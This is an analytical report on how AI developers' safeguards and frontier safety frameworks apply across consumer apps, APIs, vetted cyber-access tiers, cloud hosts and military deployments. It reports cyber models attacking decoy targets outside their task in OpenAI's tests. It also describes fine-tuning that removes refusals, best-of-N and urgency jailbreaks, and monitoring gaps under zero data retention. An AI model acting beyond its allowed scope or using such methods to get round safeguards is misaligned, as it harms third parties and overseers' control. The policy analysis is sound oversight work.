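The difference between the two routes would be bigger for a fifteen-year-old asking how to hide an eating disorder. ChatGPT has a version for teenagers that OpenAI designed to reduce exposure to such content. Unless the firm builds something similar into the study app, the only safeguard there would be the model's own training, because a classifier trained to spot biological weapons would not flag the question.

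| Safeguard | Where it sits | In the company's chat app | Through the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The model | Yes | Yes, but fine-tuning can weaken them |
| Weapons classifiers | The company's server | Yes | Yes, except for vetted customers with exemptions |
| Later monitoring | The company's server | Yes | Yes, as far as the contract lets the company keep the data |
| Account bans | The company's server | Remove one user | Usually remove the developer and all its users |
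| System prompt | The app | The company writes it | The developer writes it |
| Age checks and parental controls | The app | If the company has built them | If the developer has built them |

### Anthropic's weapons classifiers

In October 2024, Anthropic made a non-binding plan to apply its standard safeguards to general access, giving "Claude.ai and our API" as examples. It did so the following May with Claude Opus 4, using its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which are designed for models that could help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not established that Opus 4 needed these safeguards, but applied them as a precaution because the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests.

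The main safeguard is a set of classifiers that check the model's inputs and outputs. To build them, Anthropic wrote descriptions of prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and uses that might be legitimate but could also help someone make a weapon. It then generated artificial examples of each and trained language models on them to block harmful exchanges. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

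The safeguards are meant to stop long weapons projects. Experts told Anthropic that AI would contribute to weapons mostly by helping with slow work that requires repeated conversations. The company therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks, because a trick that worked only once would be little help. A person who extracts one fact, such as the chemical formula for sarin, learns little they couldn't find in a library. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the measures are not meant to address jailbreaks that aren't universal or problems unrelated to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

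Using the same classifiers on both routes makes sense for this threat, because an attacker can choose the route with the weaker protection. An API also lets an attacker test thousands of possible jailbreaks automatically. Anthropic says its classifiers are consistent even when Claude runs in another company's environment, though its later monitoring has some technical differences. That monitoring uses slower, more accurate systems to find what the classifiers missed. When Anthropic discovers a jailbreak, it generates many similar attacks and trains the classifiers on them, aiming to close the gap within days or weeks.

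In its current policy, Anthropic again promises these protections, with classifiers at least as robust as the first ones, but doesn't repeat the statement about consistency. Its accompanying recommendation for the industry refers to harm through "product surfaces", a term that most naturally includes both the app and the API.

OpenAI's commitments are less specific about differences between consumer apps and the API. Under its legal framework, OpenAI considers a model's "release and distribution strategy" when choosing safeguards, so it could protect ChatGPT and the API differently and still comply. Google's framework also doesn't require the same safeguards for both.

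### Fine-tuning weakens the model's refusals

Fine-tuning makes the API riskier than the app, even for catastrophic misuse, because it lets developers change how the model behaves before any conversation begins, whereas app users can only give it instructions.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) describes training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service for less than 20 cents. The model then followed almost any harmful instruction. Training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened its refusals somewhat, so a developer can weaken the safeguards by accident.

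In a footnote to the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic warned that it might be "difficult or impossible" for a system to pass the required jailbreak tests if untrusted users had unmoderated access to fine-tuning. Anthropic therefore filtered customers' training data for harmful content and tested whether the fine-tuned model still refused dangerous requests. It could turn off these checks in a few extremely low-risk cases involving company personnel.

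Those rules came from version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced. Its current list of protections for this level of weapons risk includes classifiers, vetting, jailbreak testing and security, but doesn't mention fine-tuning. The classifiers can make up for much of this omission, because a fine-tuned model still runs on a server where a separate program can read its answers. But they detect only the kinds of danger they were trained on, so a weapons classifier won't help if fine-tuning also makes a model more willing to encourage self-harm.

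### Deep research came to the API later

OpenAI's deep research tool searches the web for several minutes and writes a long report. OpenAI released it in ChatGPT in February 2025, but not in the API. The first version of the tool's system card said that OpenAI was keeping the model out of the API while it reconsidered its approach to persuasion. OpenAI soon reworded the card to say that its work on persuasion was separate from its release plans, so the missing API version is weaker evidence of a safety decision than it first seemed.

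The original reasoning was still sound. A propagandist using ChatGPT has to copy answers one at a time, while a program using the API could write a different message for each of a million voters and post them all. OpenAI pointed out that deep research was poorly suited to this because it was slow and expensive, but a faster model would not have that limitation.

The Preparedness Framework did not require OpenAI to wait. It covered persuasion at the time, but OpenAI rated the model Medium, which allowed release through any product or the API. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025 and made deep research models available through the API in June.

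Persuasion has partly returned because of legal requirements. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists harmful manipulation, including election interference, as a systemic risk. But OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and has not set risk tiers like the three it uses for cyberattacks. It believes monitoring after release is often better than testing beforehand. That is reasonable for influence campaigns, which depend on who spreads a message and how widely. However, monitoring is harder in the API, where OpenAI may see a marketing firm's requests for text but not where the firm posts the results.

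### Wrong answers about voting

Just before the American midterm elections of November 2026, NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong. The report drew on a study of seven AI services that Dewey Square Group carried out for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in October were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten.

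Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active, because the researchers did part of the study through an API. The nonprofit said it had compared Claude's API answers with its web answers and found them similar.

Both statements could be true if the missing safeguards made little difference. That would be worse for the public than Anthropic implied in its reply, because ordinary voters use the web version. Anthropic could help settle this by publishing which election safeguards run in its consumer apps and which run through its API. Researchers often prefer an API because they can send it hundreds of questions automatically, and they need to know which safeguards their tests leave out.

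The companies' improvements can also be specific to an app. Anthropic said it had recently changed Claude's default instructions on Claude.ai to improve its replies to people asking for voting advice. A developer who writes a separate system prompt doesn't automatically get those instructions. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* describes a partnership with Democracy Works to display reliable information about registration and polling places. A feature like this doesn't help voters who use another firm's app, even if that app runs on an OpenAI model.

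App safeguards don't always work either. NPR asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York, and all declined at first. When the reporter claimed to be in a hurry and asked again, four gave lists of candidates to a supposed liberal and a supposed conservative. Bot Mutiny cautions that the test used only a few prompts. Anthropic estimated that about 0.01% of Claude conversations in the United States included requests for voting recommendations.

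Meta gave a similar answer to a similar test in 2024. A spokesperson said that Llama 2 was "a model for developers" and that the public would use Meta AI, which mostly directed people to official sources. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that Meta then referred questions about developers' duties to its Responsible Use Guide, which did not mention elections. A company can fairly make developers responsible for what they build only if it also tells them which protections they need to replace.

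### Eight states sue over ChatGPT

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI in separate state courts. Their central argument, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), an article in the newsletter Platformer, is that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence, including mass shootings. They also allege that ChatGPT coached people to kill themselves.

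Most of these alleged harms fall outside OpenAI's frameworks. They are far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold for severe harm. The Frontier Governance Framework has a lower threshold, but it requires more than 50 deaths from a single incident, so 60 separate suicides to which a chatbot contributed would not meet it. A mass shooting could meet it, but the framework's four risk categories do not include ordinary firearms.

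The suits partly overlap with the frameworks. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that the states also object to OpenAI's "cyberhacking agents", and that Idaho warns of "civilisational collapse" in its complaint. The states are suing over all of this under consumer protection law, alleging that OpenAI misled people into thinking it tested ChatGPT adequately. If that theory holds, a company's general safety assurances could matter in court even where its framework contains no relevant commitment.

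OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders. It introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August, possibly after all the incidents in the lawsuits. But Common Sense Media, a group that reviews media and technology for families, found in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended. Its head of youth AI research also questioned whether OpenAI knows which users are children. If it doesn't, a teenager could use the adult version without these protections.

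### Grok and the limits of xAI's framework

xAI, the developer of Grok, had an unusually precise framework by the standards of the industry. In the version of August 2025, it aimed to keep Grok from answering more than one in 20 restricted questions about dangerous subjects such as biological and chemical weapons. It focused on events that could cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, as well as on losing control of a model.

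None of this applied when users of the social network X began posting photographs of real women, and in some cases children, in late December 2025 and telling Grok to undress them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI's acceptable use policy already prohibited pornographic images of real people and the sexualisation of children.

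xAI's first response also restricted image generation in one place instead of everywhere the model was available. On 9 January 2026, Grok stopped creating images for non-paying users who asked for them in public replies on X, but people could still make images in the separate Grok app and on its website. About a week later, xAI announced that it would block edits on X that put real people in revealing clothing, including for paying users.

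### Are other policies enough?

Companies have a reasonable explanation for leaving these harms out. Anthropic says its Usage Policy and societal impacts research address other concerns, and it wants to keep the Responsible Scaling Policy focused on the catastrophes it considers most important. It uses "catastrophic" for dangers such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. A board that also had to review complaints about a chatbot's tone might have less time for bioweapons. Product teams can also change a system prompt in an afternoon and learn from millions of real conversations, but safeguards against a pandemic have to be tested before one happens.

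Critics reply that the other policies are much weaker commitments. A usage policy doesn't normally specify how often a model may fail before the company has to delay a release, or who must approve the release if the model fails more often than that.

The companies do publish some tests of everyday harms. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) discusses how the company measures political bias in Claude. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI didn't say what score would have been too low to release the model.

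The critics are right about this difference. A company could keep its catastrophe framework narrow and still set a minimum score for a product used by millions of teenagers, with separate results for the app and the API. For example, it could promise that if more than 1% of its answers about voter registration deadlines were wrong, it would stop answering those questions and link to the election office instead. That test would be far easier to run than one for biological weapons, because anyone can look up the correct date.

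## Which business customers get a model with fewer safeguards?

Models with fewer safeguards go mostly to business customers that do security work. O'Shei (2026) explains in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that finding a security flaw takes the same reasoning as writing an attack for it, so a safeguard that stops attackers also hinders defenders. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore check who a customer is and relax some safeguards for those they approve, a practice called trusted access. Google did much the same when it gave Gemini 4 Argon to cyber defenders first.

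### What the frameworks say about trusted customers

Anthropic's October 2024 rule let it rely on access controls and monitoring for trusted users, as it did for its own safety testers. Anthropic called vetting these users a "compensating control" for the weaker safeguards applied to them.

The current policy covers the subject much more briefly. Among its protections against chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic lists "access controls for trusted users with exemptions to classifier guards". The policy doesn't specify who qualifies, how Anthropic will vet them, or whether it must monitor them afterwards. It does give one member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the job of reviewing major contracts such as deployment partnerships.

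Even that line barely applies to Anthropic's main trusted-access program, which is about hacking. The policy sets capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic could therefore switch off its cyber classifiers for a security firm without breaking any promise tied to a threshold. At most, it would have to report the change later.

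OpenAI has cyber thresholds that call for safeguards against misuse, but the Preparedness Framework gives trust-based access as an example of such a safeguard. OpenAI can therefore give vetted customers a model that answers almost any hacking request and still comply, as long as it judges the vetting good enough.

### Anthropic's three tiers

In early April 2026, about 50 partners had access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, an effort to secure important software, but the public did not. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by June, when Anthropic admitted more partners. Anthropic also ran a Cyber Verification Program, which relaxed the cyber safeguards on its less powerful models for vetted professionals.

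Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes how the company replaced both with a single program on 6 October. Its generally available models "block most cyber work", so many security teams now have to apply if they want to use Claude for more than routine tasks. Every tier includes the Mythos models. The tiers differ in what Claude will help with and how closely Anthropic looks at the applicant, as Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company's help page, sets out:

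| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Attacking systems with the owner's permission, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
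| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An exploit is a working attack on a particular flaw.

The vetting varies just as much. An independent researcher who wants Defense Access must show a government identity document, describe the work and accept the terms, and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs professional accreditation or other independent evidence, such as public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm can instead present a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent client document. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every applicant in depth together with the US government.

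Red Team applicants must also attest that they run background checks, control the devices their testers use and restrict outgoing network traffic. Anthropic does not describe any routine inspection to verify these attestations.

"Vetted" can mean a joint review with the government or a two-day identity check. On a Team plan, which is for smaller organisations, Defense Access applies to every user in the organisation, so Anthropic has verified the organisation but not necessarily each user.

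In every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, physical damage, and any request with a stated malicious intent. Approval changes only the cyber safeguards, so a penetration tester who asks about pathogens should be subject to the same biological classifier as everyone else. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw a customer's access if it sees activity that violates its policies.

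All of these rules are on a help page, which Anthropic can rewrite without changing its Responsible Scaling Policy.

### OpenAI's more willing models

OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals. In April, it was expanding the program to thousands of people and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Axios's *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

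The most permissive models reached far fewer customers. CyberMaterial reports that about 30 partners had the updated GPT-5.5-Cyber in June.

Since August, OpenAI has had two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that Blue removes the system-level safeguards that screen requests to general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Red customers get different models, which OpenAI has trained to refuse less.

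OpenAI measured the difference with a set of advanced requests, such as getting around a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. The table shows how many the models completed:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the screening made almost no difference on this test, because Sol's trained refusals still blocked nearly everything. Blue is more useful for everyday defence, where the screening sometimes stops legitimate work. For the most dangerous requests, access to the retrained model matters more than removing the screening.

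Red customers mainly got a model that refused fewer requests, since GPT-5.6-Cyber was not much more capable than Sol overall. It was better at turning known flaws into attacks in one test, but Sol did better in another and wrote better reports on the flaws it found.

One of OpenAI's own examples shows how much depends on who the customer is. The request was for a Mac tool that would bypass the system's password prompts and decrypt Chrome's stored cookies. Sol and GPT-5.5-Cyber refused, and GPT-5.6-Cyber helped. A tester with a client's permission might need such a tool, but a thief could use it to take over somebody's accounts. According to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch*, OpenAI had said in the spring that it would continue to block credential theft even for verified users. Helping with this request is consistent with that statement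 only if OpenAI knows whose computer the tool is for, and the request doesn't include that information.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber High for cybersecurity, the same as Sol, and released it before publishing a system card, which it promised "at a later date". Outsiders therefore had less information about the version with weaker safeguards than they usually have about a public model.

### GPT-6 Cyber

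OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it rates Critical, on 5 November 2026 and published a system card with it. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, says the model first went to a small group of customers because of concern that it could greatly aid cyberattacks in the wrong hands.

*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that the model went first to a select group within the Daybreak Red tier, with the rest of the tier due to follow in the coming weeks. Users reach it through the API or Codex, and by default API requests must come from approved networks. OpenAI also requires Red organisations to use single sign-on with multi-factor authentication.

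GPT-6 Cyber is a version of GPT-6 Astra, which the public can use with stronger safeguards. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber is better at most cyber tasks. Irregular, an outside security lab that tested both, found them broadly comparable except on long tasks with many steps, where GPT-6 Cyber was stronger. Neither could break into the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own tests. If Irregular is right, vetting mainly limits access to a version of Astra that refuses less, not one that is much more capable. Anyone who can jailbreak the public Astra would then get nearly the same model without applying, so vetting is only as useful as the safeguards on Astra.

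### What does zero data retention hide?

The 2024 rule relied on monitoring as well as vetting, but some business customers have contracts that limit monitoring. Under zero data retention, the provider does not store the customer's prompts or the model's answers. A bank might insist on this because its staff give the model confidential client records.

Classifiers can still work because they run on each exchange as it happens, but the provider can no longer look back and compare exchanges. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one gets through. Each version may look like a harmless failure on its own. Espionage and data extortion can also involve many separate requests that seem innocent when viewed individually.

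In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had finished an internal report on how new retention policies could improve its safeguards. Since 9 June, it has required that prompts and answers for its Mythos-class models be stored for 30 days on every platform that offers the models, even for customers with zero data retention. The rule covers Claude Fable, a version of Mythos that has extra safeguards and is more widely available. It changes nothing for weaker models or for the consumer apps, where Anthropic already stored conversations.

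Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations by default. A small group of reviewers can in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

Many customers in regulated industries found even this hard to accept, so Anthropic designed an alternative with more than 100 of them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the customer keeps the records in its own cloud account, and Anthropic's automated monitoring searches them and sends any warnings to the customer. No one at Anthropic has to read anything.

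Sending warnings to the customer is a good design if an employee is misusing the model or someone has stolen an employee's login, because the customer's security team wants to know and can act. It is much weaker if the customer itself is misusing the model. For example, a testing firm that secretly works for criminals would receive the warnings about its own conduct.

Anthropic introduced the storage rule because some attacks are visible only across many requests. The system meant to replace the rule was not yet generally available in early December, but Anthropic has already suspended the rule for eligible business customers, giving them zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

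### Customers with both exemptions

In April, organisations with zero data retention could not apply for relaxed cyber safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* form. A company had to let Anthropic retain some of its data to be eligible for fewer cyber blocks.

Data retention is still the default for everyone in the Cyber Verification Program, but Anthropic now lets an organisation with an exemption for Fable or Mythos use every model in the program with zero data retention, as long as the work is internal. Such a customer can have weaker cyber classifiers while Anthropic stores no records that it could check for patterns.

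The argument for trusted access was that other controls would make up for the missing ones. Here Anthropic has relaxed two controls for the same customer and is relying heavily on its initial judgement of that customer. These customers may well be trustworthy, and a bank that monitors its own staff closely may be safer than a small firm whose records Anthropic keeps.

OpenAI faces the same choice. It names "preserving visibility and control in deployment" as one of the five pillars of its cybersecurity action plan. *Scaling Verified AI Access for Cyber Defenders*, an automated summary of the April expansion, mentions possible limits on zero data retention for the more permissive models. It is therefore unclear which Daybreak customers, if any, can work without stored records.

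### Whose framework applies on another company's cloud?

Many businesses use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, which offer models from several developers, instead of buying it from Anthropic. In these cases, the company that trained the model and the company that runs it each have a frontier safety framework.

Companies that host other developers' models wrote their safety frameworks mainly for their own models. Amazon's framework, published in February 2025, covers frontier models that Amazon develops. Under Microsoft's framework, published the same month, testing starts during a model's initial training, which Microsoft can do for its own models but not for a finished model that it hosts. Nvidia's framework is also about assessing the models Nvidia builds. For a business that uses Claude on Amazon Bedrock, the relevant policy is therefore Anthropic's.

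Anthropic's policy does follow the model, since its Risk Reports make no exception for hosted ones, and so do its weapons classifiers. But monitoring over time depends on what the host's systems allow, and the routes to Claude differ:

| Route to Claude | Stored records for Mythos-class models | Relaxed cyber safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | Anthropic handles them | All tiers |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic handles them | All tiers |
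| Google Cloud's Agent Platform | They stay in Google Cloud | All tiers, once the customer turns on data sharing with Anthropic |
| Microsoft Foundry | The customer sets retention for each Azure subscription | All tiers |
| Amazon Bedrock | They stay in AWS | For now, only customers exempt from data retention |

As the last row shows, customers can join the cyber program through Bedrock only if Anthropic has already excused them from data retention. Anthropic normally requires human review of automated warnings for anyone in the program, and Bedrock does not yet support that. Exempt customers can join because they aren't subject to the review. This makes sense contractually, but it looks backwards for safety, because Bedrock offers relaxed cyber safeguards only to the customers Anthropic can monitor least.

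Anthropic's *API and data retention* adds that on Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud provider is the data processor, meaning it handles data on customers' behalf. Customers have to check Amazon's or Google's documents to learn how long their data stays there. With OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft had a larger role. According to its 2025 documentation, it ran the content filters and abuse monitoring itself, and approved customers could opt out of having their prompts stored for human review. OpenAI's own monitoring promises would hardly apply to those customers.

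The big advantage of a hosted model over a downloaded one is that the developer can still have it withdrawn. InfoQ (2026) reports that on 12 June, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 arrived on Bedrock, Anthropic asked Amazon to revoke access for all users, citing a US export-control directive.

### When the approved customer has customers

A security company may want to put a more permissive model into a product it sells. The AI company will then never have checked the customers who benefit from the model.

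In June, OpenAI began to let participating security vendors use GPT-5.5 with trusted access in the products and services they provide, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Anthropic is more cautious and considers how much control the end customer has over the model. It accepts applications from firms whose own staff use Claude and give customers only the finished work. It also accepts defensive products in which customers can't direct the model or see its raw answers, if Anthropic can retain the data. It does not yet approve products that let customers write prompts.

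This line is sensible because a customer who can prompt the model effectively has the vendor's approval without having been vetted. Anthropic reviews each product separately, and a firm that serves customers without permission can lose its place in the program.

Third-party tools also have to pass the conditions on to their users. Before the October merger, the coding tool Cursor told its users that choosing a cyber-verified Claude model would turn off zero data retention for that model. Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards* states that the company "cannot honor your data retention policy for those requests".

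### Does vetting make up for the missing safeguards?

Defenders do benefit from these models. In early research, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, rated as high severity. Mozilla has since fixed many of them. In the kernel, or core, of a popular operating system, GPT-5.6-Cyber found more than 400 flaws that could give an attacker greater control of a computer. OpenAI argues that attackers will soon have comparable tools, so defenders need to use the time they have.

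But Anthropic (2026) admitted in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk sufficiently, even though its partners had found many vulnerabilities. People still have to verify what the models find. If verification is the bottleneck, giving exploit-writing models to another thousand customers may help less than giving maintainers the means to check and fix the flaws already on their lists.

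O'Shei objects that big vendors get a head start while the volunteers who maintain the open-source code their products rely on do not. Both companies have partly addressed this. Anthropic accepts individual maintainers for Defense Access and offers open-source projects free scans by its strongest models, and OpenAI is giving individual researchers early access to Astra. But individual maintainers still can't apply for Anthropic's Red Team tier, no matter how good their record is.

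The stronger doubts are about risks that vetting can't detect. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's account of its program describes a vetted defender using the model to attack someone, so the evidence for them comes from related failures.

Stolen accounts are the best documented. Anthropic reports that some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen or misappropriated business customer credentials, which it says is hard to detect without monitoring traffic. Vetting doesn't prevent this, because the thief inherits the customer's approval. Better login security helps, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened theirs. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September, and its approved-network rule for GPT-6 Cyber should make a stolen API key useless on other networks. Anthropic still lets Defense Access customers use API keys that last up to seven days,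 so someone who copied a new one could use it for a week. Anthropic will stop accepting these keys in this tier on 15 December.

The closest case involving insiders is the setting that left Anthropic's contractors, who weren't customers, without bioweapon classifiers or logging. A company that has zero data retention and turns on Defense Access for its whole Team plan would be taking a similar risk on purpose.

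Vetting customers also doesn't prevent the model itself from misbehaving. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks "whether from misuse or misalignment". To test for misalignment, it again surrounded a hard task with decoy targets. Without safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked the decoys in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. With the instructions, OpenAI saw no such attacks from GPT-6 Cyber.

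The improvement is large, but in November OpenAI was opening the older model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to every Daybreak Red customer while a select group tried GPT-6 Cyber first. This follows from the ratings, since GPT-5.6-Cyber is only at the High level. Most Red customers therefore began with the model more likely to act outside a client's network, and even an honest, fully vetted tester might not notice in time. Monitoring could catch this, though Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra, the model GPT-6 Cyber is based on, is harder to monitor through its written reasoning under some adversarial conditions.

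In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares Anthropic's program with the rules that make American banks verify their customers' identities. The comparison is useful because banks also watch for suspicious payments after the account is open, since an honest customer can turn dishonest or lose control of the account.

By that standard, trusted access is easiest to defend when a small team uses approved devices and the provider can review its work. It is hardest to defend when a large organisation has relaxed classifiers and no stored records. Anthropic could close the widest gap by making customers wait for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards before receiving both exemptions. It could also publish how many organisations have both now, without revealing any customer's data.

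## Do the commitments reach government and military use?

A government agency is outside the company that supplies its model, so commitments about external deployment should cover it. It is hard to tell whether they do in practice, because the frameworks contain little about government customers and much of the evidence is classified or redacted. The best public description of a military deployment comes from a lawsuit between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. According to the court's account, Anthropic could not see how the military used its model or stop the model from giving a dangerous answer.

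### What the frameworks say about governments

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic mentions government systems as a place where a misaligned model might one day commit sabotage, but it expects this danger to reach governments only "down the line", after AI companies. The danger may arrive sooner than that. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. The stakes of such use are very high, although it is unclear how much the models did without supervision.

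Anthropic also lists weapons development among the fields where automated research could threaten international security. But it currently tests only for automated AI research, so a model would not reach the threshold just by greatly speeding up a government's weapons program.

Risk Reports cover every "publicly deployed" model and some "internally deployed" ones. A model that Anthropic makes only for national security agencies doesn't clearly belong to either group. Anthropic might treat it as a version of a public model and analyse the two together. But if the government version refused far fewer requests, tests of the public model would be a poor guide to it.

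Anthropic can redact a Risk Report to comply with national security restrictions, but it has to disclose that it has done so. Even outside reviewers don't receive information that the law forbids Anthropic to share, so a reviewer without a security clearance might learn very little about a classified deployment.

OpenAI applies its Frontier Governance Framework to models it has deployed externally, which should include a model on a military network. In the framework, governments are mainly advisers. OpenAI consults them about which risks are severe, and wants their help studying nuclear weapons because it can't fully do so without classified information. Safeguards can vary with how OpenAI distributes a model, so it could decide that soldiers with security clearances need fewer safeguards than the public.

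Google counts government systems as external deployments, but a trial at a single agency might be small and private enough to qualify for the company's low-risk exception. Google could then begin the trial without a full capability assessment if its governance function approved. A release to the whole military would be too large for that exception.

### What runs on a classified network?

In July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to the *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, intelligence and defence agencies had already been using Anthropic's Claude since November 2024 through Palantir, which supplies software to the military. In March 2025, the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a group of models Anthropic makes for national security customers.

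The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how Claude Gov's safeguards differ from those of the commercial version. Neither side disputed these facts.

| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Makes the model follow human values and intentions more reliably | The same approach, in models tailored to government work |
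| Automated safeguards | Detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene | Record risk scores for prompts but can't intervene |
| Anthropic's view of the results | Yes | No |
| Usage policy | Standard | Fewer restrictions, which Anthropic can't enforce technically |

Once Anthropic delivers the model to the Pentagon or one of the Pentagon's main contractors, Anthropic can't read the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change how the model behaves, Anthropic has to train a replacement.

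For catastrophic risks, the biggest difference is that Claude Gov's automated monitoring can't block an answer, while the classifiers on Anthropic's public products can cut off one about making a biological weapon. If a user jailbroke Claude Gov, the monitoring might record a high risk score, but the user would still get the answer. Anthropic also wouldn't learn of the new jailbreak, and so couldn't train its classifiers on it, unless the agency reported it.

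This doesn't necessarily break Anthropic's policy. The company first used its stronger weapons safeguards in May 2025, two months after the Pentagon started using Claude Gov. The earliest Claude Gov models may not have been capable enough to need those safeguards. For later models, Anthropic could rely on its exemption for trusted users, which also covers vetted businesses, but readers can't tell from the policy whether it does. On a classified network, the agency, not Anthropic, decides which individuals get access.

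In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which shows why agencies want fewer refusals. Anthropic then worked with the government and other firms to make the model usable for the CDC's work. An exemption makes sense for people whose job is to study dangerous diseases. Logistics officers don't need the same exemption, but nothing public shows whether Claude Gov treats the two groups differently.

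Even less is known about the other companies' models. On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to use eight companies' technology on classified systems. The companies include OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI. In *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), Senator Warren's office complains that the Pentagon released "no meaningful information" about contractual guardrails.

*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official comparing ChatGPT and Grok in Maven, a military system that Palantir supplies. Versions of these models tuned for government also run on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work. One official complained that users there couldn't build agents or connect the platform to their inboxes. These limits make GenAI.mil less useful, but they also give a misaligned model fewer opportunities for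 sabotage. It isn't public whether the models on classified networks have similar limits.

### Surveillance and weapons come under a different policy

The 2026 dispute was about Anthropic's usage policy, which is separate from its framework. The policy's military version was already looser than the commercial one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

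Neither prohibition comes from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which has no threshold for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Anthropic could have dropped both without breaking the policy. Even if the Pentagon had accepted both, Claude Gov would have had no classifier that could block an answer about a biological weapon.

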